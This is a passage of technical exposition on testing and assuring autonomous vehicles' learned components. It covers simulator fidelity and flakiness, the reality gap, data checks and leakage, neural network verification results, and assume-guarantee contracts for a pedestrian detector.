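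One remedy is to use several simulators and give more weight to results on which they agree, since these are more likely to be reliable (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025). In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two general-purpose simulators together predicted the failures of a lane-keeping system better than either did alone. However, the researchers compared the predictions with a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a vehicle, rather than with a real vehicle. Agreement is also uninformative about conditions that neither simulator models. For example, if both leave out drops on the lens, their agreement doesn't show how the system would perform in rain.

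### When the same test gives different results

Results can differ even within one simulator. Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the system. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) covers five combinations of simulator and driving system, with each test run ten times. In the worst combination, which used the simulator BeamNG, 74% of the tests gave mixed results on whether the car kept its distance from other vehicles. With the driving system Pylot in the simulator CARLA, 6% did. In a simple setup that tested only lane keeping, about 1% of the tests were flaky.

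Flakiness affects how many failures testers find. For the distance requirement, Amini and colleagues found 19 failing tests with Pylot when they ran each test once and 66 when they ran each one ten times. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle can handle a scenario. The count of 66 doesn't give the failure probability, because a test counted as failing if it failed at least once in ten runs.

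Engineers can't eliminate flaky simulation results by discarding absurd runs. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible behaviour in only one, in which the streets disappeared. In other tests, the car hit another vehicle in only some runs, or stayed put after a traffic light turned green. They also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test was flaky. These worked fairly well and would let testers repeat only the tests flagged as flaky.

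In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in the CARLA simulator, but none were in MetaDrive. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (parts of the program running at the same time) as possible causes of flakiness.

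Variation between simulated runs can be realistic, because real encounters vary too. If the delivery vehicle fails in three of ten runs because the simulated pedestrians change their pace as real ones do, the 30% failure rate is useful. But variation in CARLA can also have causes that don't exist on the road. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that positions in repeated runs deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres, which can determine whether a vehicle hits a pedestrian. The variation stayed within acceptable limits only if the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision. A failure rate measured on an overloaded computer therefore partly reflects the load. A deterministic simulator avoids this problem, but its results can still be wrong.

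### Simulated and physical cars

Researchers have compared simulation with reality mostly on small model cars, because full-size tests are expensive and dangerous. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. They tested three lane-keeping networks while adding blur, fog and other disturbances to the camera images, in 285 combinations. In 58% of these, simulation and reality produced equally severe failures or no failure in either. Failures were worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. With adversarial attacks, the results were worse in simulation in 44% of cases and never worse in reality.

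The networks' steering angles had similar distributions in simulation and on the real car, but the cars' paths differed. Comparing only the angles would have made the simulator look accurate. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and the real car, so some of the differences may come from the networks' weights rather than the simulator.

The researchers also found a way to run fewer tests on the real car. The real car failed in 25 of the 86 test conditions that the simulated car handled without a failure. They measured each network's uncertainty by repeating its calculation with parts of the network randomly switched off and seeing how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the 42 tests with the highest uncertainty on the real car would have found 21 of the 25 failures with about half the work.

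Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separate networks by using the same driving software in every setting. One of the two systems they tested found obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light, and the other was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

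| System and course | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation did not reproduce real failures of the lidar system, and it produced failures of the camera system that did not occur in reality. The samples are small. If simulation made no difference, the four failures in 16 lidar runs would occur all in simulation or all in reality about 8% of the time. For the camera system at the bend, the corresponding probability is below 1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

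When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its failures came from perception. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, and its turning radius in left turns was 45% too small. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed this error, but the camera system still failed all five runs because its pictures were simulated. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all three cases. The tests used slow cars in rooms without traffic, so the percentages don't apply to road vehicles. But a simulator for full-size vehicles also has to reproduce sensor data, and in more varied surroundings.

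### Measuring fidelity

A simulator can be faithful enough for one claim and not for another. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure for claims about the failure probability per scenario. They call it risk estimation fidelity, and a simulator achieves it for a tolerance ε and an error level α if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

Here θ̂ₛ and θ̂ᵣ are the failure probabilities estimated from simulated and real tests. The difference between them has three parts:

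θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ)

The gap between the failure rates measured in simulation and on the road has three parts. Two are sampling errors, one in each measured rate, which shrink as engineers run more simulated and real tests. The third is the difference between the true failure probabilities in simulation and on the road, which shrinks only if engineers improve the simulator.

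In Zhao and colleagues' example, a failure is a near miss, and the simulator passes if there is at least a 95% probability that its failure rate is within two percentage points of the real one. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Allowing for sampling error, Zhao and colleagues calculate only an 83% probability that the difference is within the tolerance, so the simulator does not pass. With 102 near misses in 4,000 simulated scenarios, the probability rises to 91%, still too low. The engineers then improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, and pass.

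Next, the engineers run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulated runs can't narrow that range unless the engineers have other reasons to trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues say those reasons have to come from the quality of the simulator's physical models and how well it was developed. If the engineers keep adjusting the simulator until it passes, they should also collect new road data, because otherwise they may only be fitting it to random variation in one sample.

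The measure works least well for the rare failures that matter most. Suppose the real delivery vehicle misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the simulated one never misses. There is a 95% chance that 500 real encounters contain no miss. Both estimated miss rates and their calculated standard errors would then be zero, so the simulator would pass with any tolerance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation breaks down when failures are rare and that a small real sample will usually contain none.

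The measure has two further limits, even when failures are common. The estimates can agree even if the failures are different, for example if the simulated vehicle fails to detect children and the real one fails to detect adults. The measure also gives equal weight to errors in both directions, although failing to reproduce a real hazard in simulation is usually much worse than producing a false one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a later version should account for this asymmetry.

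### Learned simulators

Engineers traditionally build simulated streets from hand-made objects and physical equations, whereas a learned simulator generates them with a neural network. In February, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, which it adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose system for generating interactive 3D environments. The model produces camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, in some cases with a written prompt. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the car's sensors would have recorded.

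The simulator's main advantage is the variety of situations it can generate. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, these can include situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a flooded street with floating furniture. These could help engineers find faults. If the simulated car drives into the flood, they can examine why and perhaps reproduce the failure on a test track.

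A good result is harder to interpret because the simulator is itself a data-driven system. Its elephant is a prediction of how an elephant would look to Waymo's sensors. Waymo trained the simulator to use what Genie 3 had learned from 2D video to generate lidar data, but for the rarest scenes there may be no real lidar recordings to compare with the output. The announcement shows many examples but gives no measurements of fidelity. A scene that looks convincing to a person can still differ from reality in ways that affect a detector, as the adversarial attacks on the small cars show.

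A learned simulator needs much the same assurance as the vehicle it is used to test. Its developers have to test it under the conditions they will use it for, and test it again after retraining, because the new version may render rain or pedestrians differently. If they train the simulator and the vehicle's object detector on the same recordings, both can have the same gaps. For example, a simulator trained on few recordings of children in wheelchairs may render them badly or rarely generate them, so tests don't reveal that the detector is also weak at recognizing them. Even when a simulator can generate a rare scene, engineers still need to know how often the scene occurs in reality to set the weights in importance sampling.

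### Replaying a drive with a different decision

Simulators can also do counterfactual replay, which starts from a recorded drive and changes what the vehicle did. Waymo gives the example of checking whether its car could have safely kept going when it had yielded.

The first difficulty is computing what the sensors would have recorded in places the vehicle never went. According to Waymo, methods that only reconstruct a scene from the recorded pictures produce visibly flawed images when the new route is too far from the original, whereas its learned simulator fills in the missing parts realistically. Those parts are generated, however, so the further the new route departs from the original, the less the replay depends on the recording.

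The other difficulty is that people would have reacted to a different decision by the vehicle. Suppose the delivery vehicle waited at a junction while a cyclist approached from 20 metres away at 5 metres per second and rode past. Engineers want to know what would have happened if the vehicle had gone first, blocking the cyclist's way for five seconds. If the simulated cyclist repeats the recorded ride, they hit the vehicle after four seconds. If they start braking after one second, at 2 metres per second squared, they stop almost 9 metres short. If they are distracted and start braking at the same rate only after three seconds, they hit the vehicle at about 2.2 metres per second.

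The recording is the same in all three cases, so the result depends entirely on the assumed reaction. Assuming that the cyclist never reacts makes the vehicle's decision look too dangerous, and assuming that the cyclist always brakes promptly makes it look too safe. Engineers can repeat the replay with a range of reaction times and report how often the vehicle and cyclist collide, but they need evidence of how often each reaction time occurs. Recordings of drives in which the vehicle went first could provide this evidence, but they may be misleading because the vehicle will mostly have gone first when the cyclist was far away or already slowing down.

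## Static checks on data, code and neural networks

Static analysis examines a system without running it, so it can cover every record in a data set, every use of a variable in a program, or every input in a stated range, rather than only the inputs chosen for a test or simulation. In a data-driven system, engineers can apply it to the data, the code that processes the data, and the trained network.

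### Checking the data

The simplest data checks compare each record with a schema, which lists the fields a record must have and the values each may take. For the delivery vehicle's training images, the schema might require a label of "person" or "no person", a recording time, and pixel values from 0 to 255. A range check on average brightness would also reject completely black images. These checks need few resources and catch broken cameras and failed file transfers. They don't catch a picture of a child with the label "no person", because that is a permitted label.

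Finding wrong labels requires a second opinion. Suppose two people independently label the same 10,000 pictures and each gets 1% wrong. They will disagree on about 198 pictures, which a third person can check, and both will be wrong on only about one. But if the instructions don't say whether someone on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, both people may make the same mistake every time, and comparing their labels won't reveal it.

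Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and programs have done to them since. It is useful against poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. An attacker might add a few hundred pictures of people wearing a yellow badge, all labelled "no person", so that the vehicle learns to ignore anyone with such a badge. Every picture passes the schema check, and the test score stays high because nobody in the test set wears the badge. If engineers know who supplied each picture, they can inspect or remove everything from a source they no longer trust. However, provenance doesn't show that the data are correct, because a trusted camera with a dirty lens can produce bad pictures whose origin and history are fully recorded.

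*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of systems such as autonomous vehicles and industrial sensors, and identifies 16 kinds of concern about data. None of the studies covered the whole life cycle. Eleven dealt with monitoring during operation, but only three considered the quality of labels, and only three covered ways to protect training data or model updates from corruption. This imbalance is large, although the search probably missed some work on labels because it required words such as "trust".

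This imbalance matters because a fault in the training data can also disable the monitor. For example, a wrong exposure setting might make all the delivery vehicle's training images too dark, with an average brightness of 80 instead of 110. A monitor that uses these images as its baseline might signal a fault whenever the average leaves the range from 65 to 95. It would then accept dark images from every vehicle with the wrong setting and signal a fault when a mechanic corrects the setting on one vehicle. Gopinath and colleagues warn more generally that a monitor that compares new data with a corrupted baseline may miss the original fault or detect only a later symptom.

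They pieced this argument together from several studies, none of which demonstrated the whole sequence. A simulation of hydraulic equipment supports the first half. Its recall, the share of true cases detected, fell from 91.1% to 78.3% as a sensor drifted over repeated rounds of training. Independent reference data can interrupt the sequence. In the example, a few pictures from a separately calibrated camera would reveal the wrong exposure.

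### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences training, which usually makes the test score too high. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three forms. In overlap leakage, the same records or copies of them are in both the training and the test data. In multi-test leakage, developers use the same test data repeatedly to choose between candidate models. In preprocessing leakage, they calculate something from all the data, such as an average for scaling, before splitting off the test set.

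One example of preprocessing leakage uses 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns, with random labels. The columns contain no information about the labels, so a test without leakage should give an accuracy of about 50%. The program first selects the 25 columns that best match the labels across all 200 rows, and only then splits the rows into training and test data. With 10,000 columns to choose from, some match the labels by chance in both parts, so the program reports an accuracy of 76%.

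Preprocessing leakage is rarely this harmful. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and leaky versions of the same procedure on up to 2,047 tabular data sets, using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Leaky procedure | Average increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling and similar preprocessing on all the data | At most 0.005 |
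| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing the best of several candidates on the test data | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Duplicating rows across the split, in the most extreme settings | More than 0.07 |

Scaling before the split, the mistake that textbooks emphasise most, hardly matters in ordinary tables. The example with random numbers is different because it has 50 times as many columns as rows. Roth also found that selecting columns too early had a larger effect, 0.018 on average, in data sets with many columns relative to rows. The gain from picking the best seed disappeared at about 5,000 rows. It is not yet known whether the same ranking holds for images and text.

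Duplicates can also remain after a careful split. *bioLeak* (2026) describes a software package for finding leakage. Its case study combined data from several studies, and some samples from different studies were nearly identical, so keeping each study on one side of the split did not guarantee independence. Similarly, the makers of the delivery vehicle might put recordings from different vehicles in the training and test sets and still have the same commuter at the same crossing in both.

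### Checking the code

A program can find some kinds of leakage by analyzing the code. Yang and colleagues built one for notebooks, the documents of code and results that data scientists often work in. It follows each data set through assignments and function calls, and labels each operation by what it does to the rows. Filling a gap with a fixed value treats each row separately, calculating an average combines rows, and some methods for balancing data duplicate them. The program then finds the calls that train and evaluate a classifier. It reports preprocessing leakage if the training data depends on an average that was calculated partly from test rows.

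The researchers ran it on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, and it reported leakage in 29.6%. It found multi-test leakage in 18.5%, preprocessing leakage in 12.3% and overlap leakage in 6.5%, and some notebooks had more than one form. The overall rate of reported leakage was lower in tutorials, at 16.2%, and slightly higher in homework assignments, at 33.0%.

To check the program's accuracy, the researchers examined 100 notebooks by hand. The program gave 41 warnings, 40 of them correct, but missed 19 of the 59 real problems. The hand check found leakage in 40 of the 100 notebooks, so 29.6% is probably an underestimate. The task is difficult for people too. The first reader mislabelled seven notebooks and corrected them only after comparing the results with the program's and consulting a colleague.

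A warning doesn't show how much a score is inflated. Some repeated testing that triggers a warning may be harmless, because the developer may keep a separate test set outside the notebook. If Roth's measurements apply, developers should deal with overlap and repeated testing first and worry less about scaling. They also need to search the data for duplicates, because a program that reads only code cannot detect that two files contain the same pictures.

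Later tools build on this work. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) presents an extension for a popular code editor that finds leakage and suggests corrections, some from a language model. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) argues for preventing leakage instead, with a programming interface that rejects a leaky step at run time. The paper reasons that language models now write these programs faster than people can review them, and tend to copy the common mistake of evaluating on the test set. Such an interface protects only the developers who use it, while a detector can also examine existing code.

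Engineers also need to compare the training code with the code that prepares inputs during operation. Suppose the training program divides pixel values by 255 and the vehicle's program doesn't. The network, which was trained on numbers between 0 and 1, then receives numbers up to 255. An ordinary type checker reports no error because both programs use an array of numbers. It could find the mismatch if the engineers declared the permitted range with each array, but having both programs call the same function is simpler. Neither measure helps with a fault below the source code, such as the compiler bug that affected Anthropic's servers.

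### Local robustness

Network verification analyses a trained network's weights, usually to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input never change the network's decision.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state the problem formally. Let x* be an input that the network assigns to class c, and let fᵢ(x) be its score for class i. The network is robust at x* within distance ε if

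f_c(x) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every class i and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

Researchers often measure the distance by the largest change in any single input value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε = 1/255 means that every colour value in a picture can become one step brighter or darker. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with three options for each there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible pictures. Nobody can test them all, so a verifier has to analyse the whole set at once.

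A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that always returns "unknown" never reports a false property as proved.

### Working out the bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values that each neuron can produce, one layer after another. Many networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a tiny detector has two inputs and the vehicle brakes when the score is above 0.5:

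score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At the input (0.6, 0.2) the score is 0.8. If each input can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies in [0.6, 1.0], and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies in [−0.6, −0.2], and ReLU turns it into 0. The score therefore lies in [0.6, 1.0], which shows that the vehicle brakes for every input in the range, without testing each one.

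The method can also give bounds that are much too wide. Take two neurons with the same input:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1]

The true value of y is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives each of the two neurons the range [0, 1] and treats them as unrelated. It therefore computes the range of y, the first value minus the second, as [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. If the requirement is that y never falls below −0.6, the verifier must return "unknown", although the requirement is true.

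Splitting the input range into ten pieces, each 0.2 wide, would prove the requirement, because the bound on each piece is at worst [−0.2, 0.2]. This is practical for one input but not for a picture with 3,072 inputs, because halving the range of each already gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

A linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by keeping track of how each neuron depends on x. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) never falls below the line x/2 or rises above the line (x + 1)/2. Therefore

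y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

y ≥ x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −1/2

The new range, [−0.5, 0.5], is half as wide and proves the requirement without splitting. The slope of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 would give [−1, 1] again. Leading verifiers search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, both neurons produce 0, so y = 0. If x is at least 0, both produce x, so y = x − x = 0. These cases cover the whole range, so y is always exactly 0. With 20 neurons that could be on either side of zero, there may be more than a million cases, so the verifier calculates bounds after each split and drops every case that the bounds already settle.

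Constraint solvers take another route to an exact answer. For each neuron h = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], the verifier introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and writes

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ a, h ≤ x + 1 − a

If a is 0, these constraints force h to be 0, and if a is 1, they force h to equal x. The verifier adds the opposite of the requirement, here y < −0.6, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. The requirement holds if no such values exist, and any that do are a counterexample. In the worst case, the running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

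### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026. Thirteen tools took part, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks for the previous year.

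The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182, showing that the network violates the property. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
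|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Correct advice for ranges of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Same class for all points in a region around a sentence's variants | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions in every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
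| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after pixel changes of up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved all 18 problems for a network with 138 million weights, but failed to solve 77 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer benchmark excluded problems that a simple method could solve.

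None of these networks is a large language model. In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the small classifier that takes that list as input.

Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved. Its makers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers counted no incorrect results against it.

The organisers counted some results from eight tools as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Not all of these were false proofs, since Agate's developer found a last-minute bug that had produced invalid counterexamples. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, whereas a false proof could put a dangerous network into service. SobolBox had two incorrect results, and its developer acknowledges that it is unsound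 because it can report a property as proved after only sampling the inputs.

False proofs are also harder to detect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to supply a proof that another program can check. A false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark's makers know the right answer. In the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the overall winner. The benchmark's makers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so other tools' results were unlikely to expose a mistake. ACT may be right, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks and solved only 49 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100.

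### From "verified" to "safe"

Even a correct proof may concern the wrong property. A proof of local robustness, like a passed metamorphic test, shows that similar inputs get the same decision, not that the decision is right. For the detector with the 1.3-metre cut-off, a verifier can prove that every height from 1.15 to 1.25 metres gets the same answer, but that answer is "litter bin", so the vehicle still hits the child. Engineers would rather prove that the detector recognises every pedestrian, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

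Local proofs also cover very small neighbourhoods. One competition benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves by a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. When a pedestrian takes half a step, thousands of pixels change by far more than 1/255. Proofs around 30,000 recorded pictures therefore give almost no direct information about the next picture the vehicle will take. If engineers draw the 30,000 pictures at random from the operational profile, and the detector is correct and provably robust on all of them, they can apply the 3/p rule. But the result is a statistical bound and depends on all the assumptions behind such bounds.

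Robustness over larger neighbourhoods is hard to achieve. The competition report includes ten-class image classifiers that were trained specifically to be easy to verify. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. All of these accuracies are too low for a pedestrian detector.

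The network that runs in the vehicle may also differ from the one in the proof. Most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave normally in the verifier's calculation but maliciously on a particular kind of computer. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the malicious behavior.

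An attacker manipulated these networks. Without such manipulation, rounding usually changes a network's scores only slightly, so a property proved with a comfortable margin will probably still hold. However, the proof does not strictly apply to the deployed network unless it also bounds the rounding error. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantised networks, which avoid the problem by calculating with whole numbers.

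A proof about one component also leaves out the rest of the system. The detector may recognise a person in time while the braking software responds too late. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues therefore combine analysis of the component with analysis and testing of the whole system. They also aim for statistical guarantees, because they think formal methods are unlikely to scale to modern networks with millions or billions of neurons. The VGG-16 result shows that size is less of a barrier than it was, at least for some properties, but even a more powerful verifier could not prove that a detector recognises pedestrians without a definition of a pedestrian, which is still missing.

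### Proofs that cover the whole input range

Defenders of verification can reply that most of these objections apply to networks that process images. When a network has only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning, engineers can often state what it should do and prove that it does so for every input value in a range.

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid a collision, have five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. The properties checked on them cover whole ranges of these inputs instead of small neighbourhoods around recorded examples, but each property still covers only part of the possible situations. When researchers first verified the networks, some problems took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

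The controller benchmark in the table goes further by requiring properties to hold in every state within the stated limits. Its networks have two to six inputs. The first property is that every state the certificate classifies as safe satisfies the safety constraints, and the second is that the system never leaves this set of states once it is inside. Three tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Each counterexample gives the engineers an exact state in which the certificate fails. The proofs depend on the equations of motion built into the networks, so they apply to a real machine only as far as those equations describe it accurately.

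The delivery vehicle's camera detector has far too many inputs for such a proof, but the vehicle could use a separate small network to decide when to brake. That network might need only the distance to the pedestrian and the vehicle's speed. Engineers could then try to prove that the network brakes in time for every distance up to 50 metres and every speed up to 25 miles per hour. The proof would assume that the distance is correct, so they would still have to test how accurately the detector measures it.

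## Model-based development around a learned component

Engineers use a system model of the vehicle and its surroundings to work out how good a learned component has to be. The model is made up of equations, state machines or logical formulas, which engineers can read and correct line by line. It can show from what distance the detector must recognise a pedestrian and how often the detector may fail, but the model can't define what a pedestrian looks like.

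This works best if the detector is a separate part. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes modular designs, in which perception passes a description of the surroundings to a planner, from end-to-end designs, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering and speed. An end-to-end vehicle has no interface between perception and braking, so engineers can only set requirements for the vehicle as a whole.

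### A contract for the pedestrian detector

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). A contains the assumptions about a component's inputs and surroundings, and G contains what the component must deliver when those assumptions hold. A component satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G, so any behaviour is allowed when the assumptions don't hold.

Suppose that the delivery vehicle must stop at least 1 metre short of a person standing in its path in all but one of 10,000 encounters. It drives at 25 miles per hour, or 11.2 metres per second. Half a second passes between taking a picture and full braking, and on a wet road the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

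d = v × t + v² / (2a) + 1 = 5.6 + 12.5 + 1 ≈ 19.1 metres

The detector therefore has to find the person in a picture taken from at least 19.1 metres away. The engineers can now write a contract for each part.

| Part | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight; the person is visible from 30 metres | Finds the person before 19.1 metres in all but one of 10,000 encounters; takes 0.1 seconds per picture |
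| Braking software | The detector reports a person | Commands full braking within 0.1 seconds |
| Brakes | The road is dry or wet, not icy | Reach at least 5 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds |

Each assumption needs support from another part's guarantee or from the operational design domain. Nothing in the vehicle can guarantee that a person is visible from 30 metres, because a child may step out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead. A better detector wouldn't help, but at 10 miles per hour the vehicle needs only 5.2 metres to stop, so the engineers might add a speed limit beside parked cars.

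The table assigns the whole failure allowance to the detector. If the brakes fail in one of every 100,000 encounters, the detector may fail in at most nine. Adding the two probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance that either fails, even if the failures are related.

Contracts also show when one component can replace another. The new component must work wherever the old one's assumptions hold and deliver at least the same guarantees. This relation is called refinement. For example, a detector that misses half as many people but works only in dry weather can't replace one that also works in rain.

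Engineers applied this idea to learned components early. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) specifies an emergency-braking system as two contracts, one for the neural network and one for the brakes and vehicle. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that can calculate the lowest acceptable detection rate from a required probability of safe behaviour.

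*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to requirements about time, such as "always" and "again and again". The method can calculate a missing component's contract from the whole system's target and the existing components' contracts, an operation called the quotient. The calculation of 19.1 metres is a simple quotient done by hand. In the paper's braking example, the vehicle must stay 1 metre clear of an obstacle over the next second, and its speed may differ from the commanded speed by 0.5 metres per second. At a distance of 5 metres, the missing component, a supervisor that sets the speed, may therefore command at most 3.5 metres per second.

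Formal contracts can expose assumptions that look harmless in prose. In an earlier version of the example, engineers assumed that the "urgent" and "warning" signals would each clear again and again. But the two signals could then alternate for ever, and the vehicle would never move. Narter and colleagues assume instead that both signals are clear at the same time again and again. However, their contracts start from the measured distance to the obstacle, so they don't cover a detector that fails to detect the obstacle.

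The same system model can also be used to generate tests. In the example, the supervisor must command a stop when an obstacle is within 10 metres, and slow a moving vehicle when the distance is between 10 and 15 metres. A program can generate tests just inside and outside each limit, with the model serving as the oracle that gives the expected command. For the detector, the model can provide only the conditions to test, such as a person 20 metres away in rain, and someone still has to supply the pictures.

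### Why the miss rate per picture is not enough

Developers usually measure a detector's misses per picture, while the contract limits its failures per encounter. Suppose that the detector examines ten pictures a second and that a single detection triggers braking. Between 30 and 19.1 metres, the vehicle takes ten pictures, so it fails only if the detector misses the person in all ten. If each miss has probability q and the misses are independent, the requirement is

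q¹⁰ ≤ 1/10,000, so q ≤ 0.398

A detector could miss a person in almost 40% of pictures and still be good enough, provided its misses are independent from one picture to the next. If it misses the same people in every picture, the permitted miss rate falls to 0.01%, about 4,000 times lower.

Even rare clusters matter. Suppose that the detector misses most people in 10% of pictures, but misses one person in 1,000, who wears unusual clothing, in 90%. The average miss rate is about 10.1%, and an engineer who assumes independence would expect one failure in about 9 billion encounters. The actual rate is

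0.001 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.00035

or one failure in about 2,900 encounters, more than three times the permitted rate. This calculation still treats the misses as independent for any one person, which is optimistic.

In simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short. *The missing link* (2021) therefore proposes that a safety case include a formula linking misses in single images to dangerous sequences of misses.

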